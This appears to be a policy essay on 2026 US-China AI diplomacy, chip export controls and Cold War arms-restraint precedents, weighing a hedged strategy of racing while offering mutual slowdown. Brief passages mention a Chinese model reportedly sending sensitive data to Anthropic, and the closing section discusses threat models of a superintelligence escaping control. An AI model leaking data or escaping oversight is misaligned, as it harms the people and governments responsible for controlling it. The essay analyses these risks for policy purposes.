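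Even so, on 20 September Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Their talks in New York also covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state actors for cyber or biological attacks. Bessent said Beijing was interested because Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their country's open models were (Brown 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He mentioned an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. If he was right, China joined the talks more out of concern about its own models than because of American pressure.

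The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the AI talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). But the AI talks took place within the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same senior officials were dealing with AI incidents, tariffs and rare earths that weekend, so a serious quarrel over trade could easily have prevented the AI meeting too.

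Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September with an agreement on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would occur "by November 2026" and China's State Council as saying "in November 2026". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications and extended their trade truce by two months.

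Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The channel could still help a later pacing agreement. For example, a quick exchange might clear up a false alarm about a data centre before either side retaliated. But the two governments would need to widen the channel's purpose, because they designed it for accidents and attacks, and neither has promised to answer questions about its own projects.

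### The rule of 16 November

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said in New York that he expected their summit to bring progress on AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and keeping humans in command of them.

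On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, restricting remote access to advanced American chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Sellers also face extra licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion.

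According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for some kinds of data centre access. TPP (total processing performance) is the government's measure of a chip's speed, and 12 million is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would take about a month to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, and more than eight years to complete a run 100 times larger. The threshold is far below what a company would need to train a leading model.

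The rule helps a hedged strategy by making rented computing easier to monitor, because someone has to record who is using the chips, but it may also hurt the strategy by pushing Chinese companies to train more of their models at home. The restriction gave the United States a concession it could safely offer, but Washington did not tell China what would get the restriction lifted.

China objected the next day. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and contrary to the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Beijing was accusing Washington of breaking a consensus between the two presidents,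 though Washington might regard chips and AI safety as separate subjects.

Xi went ahead with the meeting. He greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, and they talked for about an hour on 19 November. Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit let Xi show that Beijing could sustain engagement with Washington while hosting a major regional gathering. Cancelling would have embarrassed Beijing as host, so the meeting is weaker evidence that China tolerates chip controls than an ordinary round of talks would have been.

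### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him calling this one of the trip's main achievements. He added that competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but mentions no military agreement. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but without a shared text it is hard to know what he agreed to. Bessent himself spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and the second phrase would leave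 room for autonomous weapons in smaller operations.

The understanding goes further than the Lima statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is still a mild form of use restraint. A human officer could still order an attack that AI had planned, and either country could use AI to threaten the other's survival, as long as a person made the decision. There is also no known way to check compliance, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had considered a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

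### Did pressure on one track damage the other?

The table sets out the main episodes. The first and fourth concern Taiwan, and the rest concern chips.

| Date | American step | Chinese response | What happened to talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Pelosi visits Taiwan | Suspends or cancels eight kinds of talks and cooperation | Climate talks resume after the November summit; some other work stops for 15 months |
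| October 2022 | First broad chip controls | Protests | The leaders meet five weeks later |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip controls | Protests | The leaders agree on AI talks a month later |
| July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | Suspends arms control talks | The leaders still issue the nuclear statement in November |
| December 2024 | Tighter chip controls | Bans exports of three metals | The AI channel lapses when the US administration changes |
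| June 2026 | Move to close chip loopholes | Protests | AI talks go ahead in September |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access to chips | Threatens countermeasures | The leaders meet three days later |

China has not publicly broken off AI talks over any of these chip controls. This is fairly good evidence that Washington does not have to choose between controls and talks. It also suggests that a crisis over Taiwan is a greater danger to an AI agreement than another chip rule. Xi raised Taiwan in Shenzhen, where he urged the United States to "avoid major setbacks" over it.

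A pacing agreement may not be as robust. China gave up nothing by attending these talks, and got regular access to senior American officials. Keeping an agreement that limited its training runs would require much greater sacrifice, and Chinese officials who disliked it could use each new chip rule as a reason to leave. The controls may also have made Beijing less willing to discuss a slowdown in the first place, an effect the table cannot show.

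There is no evidence that the talks slowed either country's AI development, and neither president has offered to postpone anything. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Chinese companies may now be falling behind because they have fewer chips and less access to American models, but that would be a result of pressure rather than restraint.

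### Did the talks weaken the controls?

Critics of engagement worry that officials will soften chip controls to protect a summit. The trade truce has already softened them at least once. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to subsidiaries in which they owned at least half. China replied with broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Busan that October, each side agreed to suspend its new measures for a year.

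A second possible case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026, Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump then suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

In a joint statement, the departments of Commerce and Justice gave a different account. They said Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list the following month. American agents and Singaporean police then inspected Megaspeed, and the Justice Department took over the criminal case. This suggests that the government was pursuing Megaspeed throughout, though it doesn't explain why formal restrictions took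 so long.

In both cases officials seem to have been protecting trade relations, not AI safety talks. The November rule is a counterexample to the critics' worry, because Washington issued it three days before a summit at which it wanted Chinese cooperation on AI. But it also came a week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The administration might have waited until after the Shenzhen summit if the scandal had not put it under pressure.

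Congress may make future concessions harder. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. These bills would reassure people who fear that a president will trade away the American lead. They would also make it harder for a president to promise relief from the controls in return for restraint, and Beijing would want that kind of assurance before agreeing to slow down.

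### Who speaks for Washington?

Bessent leads the AI talks, but he does not run the export controls. In May he said he knew nothing about the approvals for H200 sales and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. By November he was criticising Commerce in public. After Shenzhen he played down the disagreement, saying that all officials were committed to following Trump's instructions. In September, Trump had ruled out making Bessent his AI czar and said he would appoint an adviser, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026).

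Asia Society traces such confusion to a gap between expertise and authority. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing frontier models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. In April, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The National Security Agency has more power, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for early talks with China. The Treasury has the president's confidence but only a small AI staff. China has a similar problem: many ministries are involved, and no body has clear authority to evaluate frontier models. Asia Society expects that building a layered system of technical exchanges and political oversight will take at least one to two years.

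Bessent's statements are also hard to reconcile. In October, a month after he ruled out a pause, Axios asked him about executives who feared losing control of their models, and he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." He may have meant that companies are responsible for their own safety while the government keeps racing. But that reading leaves Beijing with no offer to consider, because nothing China does would affect whether an American company slows down.

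Divided responsibility is a particular problem for a hedged strategy because tit-for-tat works only if each government can tell what the other is responding to. The November rule was a response to smuggling and remote access, and it isn't clear that China could have prevented it by saying anything in the AI dialogue. If Washington later tightened a control because inspectors had found a hidden data centre, Beijing might mistake that for another routine chip rule. To make the connection clear to China, an administration would need to put one official in charge of both the offer and the penalties, or at least state publicly which controls depend on China's conduct in AI.

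### Before the Miami summit

As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the AI dialogue session due in November was held. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' meeting may have replaced the session, or officials may have met quietly. China also does not appear to have taken the countermeasures it threatened. It still could, since less than three weeks have passed and its August measures followed months of American restrictions.

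Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which could set a timetable for the AI dialogue and name the officials responsible for it. But trade is likely to be the most urgent business in Miami. The two sides still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what to do about their truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. China will therefore be deciding how to respond to the chip rule while it bargains over tariffs.

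## What became of Cold War offers of restraint made during an arms build-up?

The closest precedent for a hedged AI strategy is NATO's decision in December 1979 to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate limits on them. The decision led to a treaty that abolished the missiles on both sides, but only after eight years, a Soviet walkout from the talks and a change of leader in Moscow. Other Cold War offers brought a matching step within days, no response or, in one case, a secret weapons programme.

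### NATO's double-track decision

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile, multiple-warhead missile that threatened Western Europe, where NATO had no land-based missiles of similar range. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* points out that Moscow decided to deploy the SS-20 while Western governments were discussing new nuclear weapons of their own, so each side's plans encouraged the other's.

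NATO (1979) announced that it would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missile launchers and 464 cruise missiles, all with single warheads. It would also withdraw 1,000 American warheads from Europe, whatever the Soviet Union did. The 572 new warheads had to fit within the reduced total, so the existing stock would fall by 1,572.

The communiqué also set out terms for talks between the United States and the Soviet Union alone, starting with their land-based missiles in this class. Both countries would have the same ceilings and rights, and each would need to be able to verify the limits. In practice, NATO gave Moscow until 1983, when deployment would begin, to stop adding SS-20s. But the communiqué did not specify how much Soviet restraint would be enough to cancel the deployment. NATO promised only to examine its needs "in the light of concrete results".

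In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would deploy none of its planned intermediate-range missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Talks opened on 30 November. Moscow complained that the talks left out British and French nuclear weapons, according to the encyclopaedia entry *NATO Double-Track Decision*. The Soviet delegation walked out in 1983, when the West German parliament approved the deployment and the first missiles arrived.

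A little over a year later, the two governments agreed to new talks. Moscow then insisted that any missile deal also limit Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to build defences against nuclear missiles, partly in space. The 1986 summit in Reykjavik failed over this demand. In February 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, dropped it, and he later agreed to destroy a newly deployed shorter-range missile as well, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). The State Department history *Milestones* notes that the Reagan administration was more inclined to accept zero missiles because it had first proposed the idea. Moscow had accepted terms it rejected six years earlier, which is a good argument for leaving an offer open.

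Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 of them, according to Brookings (2016). More than two-thirds were Soviet. The treaty lasted until 2019.

The negotiators also kept the talks separate from other conflicts. Kieninger writes that Secretary of State George Shultz would not let the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan block the talks, just as President Johnson had pursued arms control during the Vietnam War. Beijing has so far been less willing to separate its talks with Washington from the issue of Taiwan.

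### Did the missiles or Gorbachev produce the treaty?

ENRS's *NATO's double-track decision* credits Western strength, arguing that the Soviet leadership could neither give up its missiles nor keep up with NATO's technology, so the decision marked the beginning of the end of the Soviet Union as a superpower. Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, puts more weight on reassurance. Many of Reagan's advisers distrusted Gorbachev, but Reagan's goodwill and clear desire to negotiate convinced Gorbachev that he could safely continue.

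The timing gives each account some support. Moscow agreed to resume talks in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took office, so the deployment did not make negotiation impossible even under the old leadership. But the concessions that made the treaty possible all came from Gorbachev. In a Politburo record published by the National Security Archive, he worried that the Americans would use drawn-out talks to gain time for SDI. He also told his colleagues that separating the issues, along with deep cuts in Soviet missiles, would make the greatest impression on public opinion abroad, which suggests he felt he had a choice.

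Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff (1993), in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, tested three explanations statistically. They used newspaper and archive reports to score how cooperative or hostile the Soviet Union was toward the United States in each of the 504 months from 1948 to 1989. Gorbachev's arrival raised the monthly score by about 35 points, after allowing for American behaviour at the time. In their model, American behaviour would have had to improve by about 145 points to have the same effect.

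They found no additional effect in the months when Moscow announced one of 21 peace initiatives. They also found that American behaviour did not harden significantly when Reagan took office, because the main downturn had come under Carter. But Soviet behaviour followed American behaviour more closely under Reagan than under Carter.

This is good evidence that Gorbachev mattered, but it cannot settle the dispute over the missiles. The scores cover the whole relationship, and a method that detects month-to-month changes could easily miss the effect of pressure that built up over several years. The method also can't show whether American pressure helped bring Gorbachev to power. Schneider and colleagues cite Thomas Risse-Kappen, usually a critic of such pressure, who thought the deployment might have helped create a Soviet coalition that favoured arms control.

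The deal probably required both NATO's missiles and a change in Soviet leadership. NATO could not have traded away missiles it did not have, and the previous Soviet leadership had refused the trade. This is only modest encouragement for a hedged AI strategy, because Washington cannot count on a new leader in Beijing before the American lead runs out.

### A bargaining chip that Washington traded, and one that it kept

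Missile defence is the usual example of a weapon built to be traded away. In 1967 President Johnson proposed limits on it, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defences saved lives. The United States went ahead with its own system. In June 1968, days after the Senate voted to fund the system, Moscow said it was ready to talk.

Shortly before the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, President Nixon won a Senate vote on a revised missile-defense system by the narrowest possible margin. He had argued that the system would strengthen his negotiators. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 then limited each country to two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each. This sequence fits the theory that a country can build a weapon as a bargaining chip. But the United States gave up little that it badly wanted, because many scientists doubted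 that the system would work and half the Senate had opposed it.

The United States highly valued its MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile attack several targets. It began flight tests in 1968 and deployed its first MIRVs in June 1970, while the Soviet Union did not test its own until 1973. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), each government proposed a ban that suited its own position. The United States, which had already done much of its testing, wanted to ban testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have given it time to catch up.

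They did not agree, and the American advantage lasted about five years. The Soviet Union then put MIRVs on its larger missiles, which could carry more warheads. By the late 1970s, American strategists feared that these could destroy American missiles in a first strike. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of SALT, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of a world with MIRVs.

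The American lead in AI looks more like MIRVs than missile defence, because officials think it is real, valuable and hard to replace. They will therefore be tempted to propose only limits that preserve it. An equal delay in training runs would preserve it, and China could be expected to respond as the Soviet Union did over MIRVs.

### Offers that the other side matched

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. The United States was far ahead in long-range nuclear weapons and was still adding missiles. Kennedy's was one of the few standing offers by a country in the lead that a rival quickly accepted.

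*Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) reports that Kennedy's team had informally consulted the Soviets before the speech. The Soviet Union stopped jamming American radio so that its citizens could hear it, and paused its own tests without announcing the pause. Five days after the speech, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days and completed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground in about six weeks. Over the following months, each announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material. They did not verify these cuts or negotiate them in detail.

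In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni found that the Soviets reciprocated in proportion to the American proposals, at least in the short run. In a passage quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), he explained that the exchange stalled that autumn because West Germany objected, an election year was approaching, and Khrushchev had begun to offer initiatives of his own. Washington had to match them or damage the new mood, and it feared losing control of the process. A government that offers AI restraint should therefore decide beforehand how far it would go if China replied with a larger step.

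The exchange did not end completely. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* argues that Etzioni missed further steps under President Johnson. But Kennedy's speech probably gets too much credit for the treaty. Goodby notes that Eisenhower had proposed technical talks in 1958 on verifying a test ban, and that Soviet scientists had agreed to a monitoring system, so negotiators had years of work to build on. The New York Review of Books later called the treaty a success only in appearance. Both countries continued testing underground and gave up no weapons.

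A larger exchange began in September 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and take its bombers off alert. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Russia continued them after the Soviet collapse. Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear reductions ever.

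Neither side asked for inspections. But the build-up was over by then, and both governments worried that somebody might steal weapons from a collapsing state. The episode shows how quickly governments can act when each wants to make the cuts anyway, but it is weaker evidence about how to persuade a rival that wants to keep building.

### Offers that the other side ignored or exploited

Gorbachev made an offer similar to Kennedy's in July 1985, when he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests, including underground ones. He extended the moratorium several times, and in February 1986 he said he was ready to accept inspectors on Soviet soil. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

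American officials also dismissed Gorbachev's January 1986 proposal to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. The head of the US arms control agency called it "largely propaganda", although Reagan welcomed it, according to documents from the National Security Archive (2016). Distrust was one obstacle to a test ban. Another was that the Reagan administration wanted to test its own new weapons and would have preferred that both countries keep testing rather than both stop. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, describe this preference as deadlock. Reciprocity cannot resolve deadlock, because a side that prefers mutual competition to mutual restraint does not fear retaliation. An offer to slow AI would fail in the same way if either government preferred a race.

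The moratorium may still have helped Gorbachev. His willingness to accept inspectors made it harder for Washington to argue that Moscow would never open its military sites, and the INF Treaty later relied on inspectors in both countries.

The worst outcome followed Nixon's decision in November 1969 to give up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else to do so. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then greatly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The convention had no inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

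That was about 16 years after Biopreparat began, nearly three times the longest detection delay in the repeated-game table above. The United States suffered little harm because its officials thought biological weapons added almost nothing to a nuclear arsenal. If it made the same mistake about AI, it could lose its lead, and work on algorithms would be even easier to disguise.

Nixon's renunciation was unilateral slowing rather than a hedged offer, because the United States did not plan to resume if the Soviet Union cheated. A threat to resume would have made little difference without a way to detect cheating.

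### How often did the rivals return each other's moves?

A list of famous cases may mislead, because historians remember offers that produced results. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), the political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman instead looked for reciprocity in the everyday dealings of the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989, using three datasets that rate reported events by how cooperative or hostile they were. Their statistical method, vector autoregression, predicts each country's behaviour from the recent behaviour of all three, which helps to separate a response to a rival from habit.

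According to Crescenzi and colleagues' summary of the results, all three countries tended to answer cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility, though they also tended to keep doing whatever they had done before. None became more cooperative after hostile treatment. The Soviet Union and China also reacted to each other's dealings with the United States, and relations between them worsened when either grew closer to Washington.

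Goldstein and Freeman also studied six cooperative initiatives, including Nixon's trip to China and Gorbachev's test moratorium. They used their estimates to simulate different strategies. The most effective strategy was a form of GRIT, Osgood's strategy of announced concessions, in which the level of cooperation rose steadily. They concluded that relations had improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back".

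The finding about hostility counts against the expectation that pressure will bring China to negotiate. But it covers only fairly quick reactions, and any effect NATO's missiles had took years. Goldstein and Freeman also expected no return to major hostility, which now looks too optimistic.

Other researchers found weaker responses. Rajmaira and Ward (1990) found no short-term reciprocity among the three powers, and found that each country mostly followed its own past behaviour and returned to a normal level of conflict after a crisis. Goldstein later concluded that the United States and China gave back less than they received. In his model in *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995), even a partial response can deter cheating if both countries care enough about the future, so the imbalance may not matter much.

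Later studies also found reciprocity outside this triangle. *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* reports that pairs of countries that reciprocate have more stable cooperation, punish lapses more often and forgive single lapses sooner. But *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) found that countries in lasting conflicts reciprocate too. In its data, long-term cooperation grew only where countries responded to each other or to the United States, but such responses were not enough to produce it.

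Governments change course slowly, which is discouraging for mutual restraint on AI. Under tit-for-tat pacing, two bureaucracies that mostly repeat last month's policy might miss a small gesture, so Washington would have to make its first steps easy to notice and keep them up for some time.

### Do rivals negotiate seriously only near parity?

If China Books Review is right that credible talks must wait until China has comparable capabilities, a lead would keep the United States safe but leave it without a negotiating partner. The table adds one earlier offer, from when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and shows who was ahead at the time of each offer.

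| Offer | Build-up at the time | Who was ahead | Reply | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy, 1946 | US making and testing atomic bombs | US | Soviet refusal | Months of debate | Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | US adding long-range missiles | US | Soviet pause and further steps | Days | Partial test ban in about six weeks |
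| Limits on missile defence, 1967 | Both developing defences | Neither clearly | Refusal, then talks | Five years | ABM Treaty |
| End to biological weapons, 1969 | US expanding its nuclear forces | Unclear | Soviet signature in 1972 | Two and a half years | Secret Soviet expansion |
| Ban on MIRVs, 1970 | US about to deploy them | US | Incompatible counter-offer | No agreement | Both deployed them |
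| Double-track decision, 1979 | NATO preparing 572 missiles | Soviet Union | Walkout, then concessions | Eight years | INF Treaty |
| Halt to all nuclear tests, 1985 | Both modernising their arsenals | Roughly equal | US kept testing | A year and a half | Soviet Union resumed |
| Withdrawal of short-range weapons, 1991 | Build-up over | US | Matching withdrawals | Eight days | Large cuts on both sides |

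The 1946 offer is the strongest evidence for the parity argument. The United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, but would keep its bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It rejected the plan and built its own bombs. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began only as the Soviet Union approached parity in long-range missiles. But by then both countries could count each other's missile silos from satellites, so better verification may be part of the reason the talks began.

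The double-track decision is a poor model for bargaining from a lead because NATO was behind. In its communiqué, NATO said the Soviet Union had parity in intercontinental weapons and superiority in the missiles that threatened Europe. NATO built its missiles to close the gap, and the talks succeeded after it had narrowed it. On this reading, China is in NATO's position today, and would be following NATO's example if it built up its AI programme and offered to stop at an equal level.

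Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, accepts that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, but thinks China needs to negotiate on AI now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. That may be good advice for Beijing, but it is a weak basis for predicting that China will negotiate, because the Soviet Union was just as vulnerable in 1946 and chose to race. Ferguson himself thinks China might respond to the danger by trying to gain control over Taiwan and its chip factories.

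Parity may also affect how much the leader wants restraint. A country with a large lead, like the runner near the finish in Goldstein and Salib's footrace, has less reason to stop competing, as the MIRV talks showed.

The test ban shows that rivals don't always need parity to agree on restraint. Moscow accepted it while far behind, but could still build missiles and test underground, so the treaty did not stop it from catching up. It refused American plans in 1946 and 1970 that would have left the United States with an advantage the Soviet Union lacked. Whether an offer let the weaker side catch up explains the record better than parity alone, though this rests on a handful of cases involving one pair of rivals. The pattern suggests that China might accept a hotline, incident reports or limits on particular uses of AI while it is behind, but will probably refuse equal delays. A shared capability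 limit would have a better chance.

### How does AI differ?

Cold War negotiators could agree to limit the number of missiles, launchers or interceptors. AI has no agreed unit, and the American lead looks much larger in hardware than in models. Two governments could not easily set equal ceilings on AI, of the kind NATO demanded, until they had decided which quantity to limit.

Even a limit on something easy to count can become less effective as technology improves. The interim agreement that accompanied the ABM Treaty froze the number of missile launchers, but MIRVs, which put several independently targeted warheads on one missile, let each country add warheads without adding launchers. Better algorithms could similarly let a country build more capable AI without adding chips, so an AI agreement that limited chips would need a way to lower the limit as algorithms improved.

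Governments also controlled nuclear weapons directly, so Kennedy could halt American tests with an order. Frontier AI is developed by private companies that compete with one another as well as with China. Ferguson describes two races, one between a few companies and one between the superpowers. He wants a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and an agreement between the two governments to stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading to other countries. An American president would need legal authority over the labs before promising Beijing that they would slow down.

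AI also changes much faster than Cold War weapons did. Crescenzi and colleagues cite Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, who argued that cooperation is easier when governments expect a long relationship, face similar stakes each time, have reliable information and learn quickly about changes. Axelrod and Keohane thought security issues usually met these conditions less well than trade did. AI may meet them even less well. The double-track decision took eight years to produce a treaty, and in that time both countries would replace their AI models many times.

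Exchanges like those of 1963 and 1991 would be fast enough for AI. But in 1963 each side could detect the other's atmospheric explosions from far away, and in 1991 both wanted the cuts whether or not they could verify them. A secret training run would be much harder to detect, and neither government has yet said it wants to slow down.

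## What does hedging cost, and is it more robust than the alternatives?

A country that hedges keeps building a lead, so it faces most of the downsides of racing, and it also spends time, money and political effort on an offer that its rival may refuse. Hedging can still be the best choice for a government that doesn't know what China wants, but not if a China that wants a deal would often mistake the offer for a trick.

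### What would the United States pay?

The United States would bear the costs of building a lead even in an ordinary race. Hedging adds the costs of offering mutual restraint.

| Cost | What causes it | Best available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over China | The offer, if China accepts a shared capability limit | All of it, or roughly four to nine months |
| Time to respond to cheating | The offer, if China accepts | Falls from 12 months to less than six over a two-year pause in Gan's main example |
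| Verification | The offer | 57% of the gain from a pause at the start, and 97% by month 18, in the same example |
| Chip sales | The lead | About $10 billion a year for one family of Nvidia chips |
| Strain with allies | Mostly the lead | None |
| Political attention | Mostly the offer | None |
| A faster race | The lead | None |

In Gan's simulations, a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If the United States pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research, the figure falls to 29%, and if China pauses too, it falls to 27%. Both of these lower figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. Most of the safety benefit of a one-year pause therefore doesn't depend on China. But pausing alone would use up the whole American lead, so Chinese participation mainly protects that lead and makes a longer pause possible.

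Verification is hard to price. Gan's monitoring cost is an illustrative number, not a sum of money, so the percentages in the table show how the burden could grow but don't provide a budget. Some verification research would be useful even if China refused the offer. For example, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI chips could estimate their location from signal delays and shut down if they had been smuggled. The same feature would help inspectors count chips under an agreement.

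A complete ban on the chip family that Nvidia sells to China under license would cost the company roughly $9.6 billion a year, based on sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, puts the cost of disruption across the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and predicts that research budgets will suffer. It gives no breakdown, and the damage is hard to see in Nvidia's recent revenue. The essay also counts the harm from China's retaliatory bans on rare earths and other critical minerals, which threatened to stop production at electric car companies and might force Western countries to rebuild whole supply chains.

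Hedging would cost more if Washington tried to protect its lead by banning Chinese models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an analyst's finding that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Airbnb and DoorDash are among the American companies that use Chinese open models.

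Some of the burden of hedging has fallen on allies. According to the Cairo Review essay, the first American controls drew Japan and the Netherlands into the contest against their will, and both were still resisting parts of the rules in 2025. MacCarthy adds that Washington has since shown that it can use export controls as a "kill switch" for American models, which will make other countries reluctant to give up Chinese ones. Allies that gave up sales to help build the lead might also object if Washington then bargained it away in a deal with Beijing that excluded them.

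The talks also need people who are in short supply. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that by putting the Treasury in charge, Washington is repeating Beijing's earlier mistake of sending diplomats instead of engineers. Treasury Secretary Bessent also runs the trade talks, which limits his time for AI.

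### Does building a lead defeat the offer?

Critics of racing worry most that an American attempt to get ahead may make China race harder, a harm nobody can put in dollars. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) makes this argument against Amodei's entente strategy. If the West pursues a decisive lead, he writes, this "virtually guarantees" that China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race", unlike an ordinary arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He expects developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially any mental task at least as well as a human, before they know how to control it, so both countries would lose as soon as either built it.

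Tegmark proposes that each country adopt binding safety standards in its own interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell any "tool AI" that met the standards, but could not build AGI until they could give numerical safety guarantees like those regulators demand for jet engines. The United States and China could later align their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

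This plan doesn't require China to trust an American offer, but each government must believe that AGI is too dangerous to build, whatever its rival does. One reader of the essay said the main disagreement was over whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. A government that feared Chinese domination more than losing control of AI would probably not stop on its own.

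In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumption, held by people who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Rivals would then have good reason to attack the project before it finished. If an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces escaped control, it would also threaten the country that built it. Even if it did not escape, the few people who controlled it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

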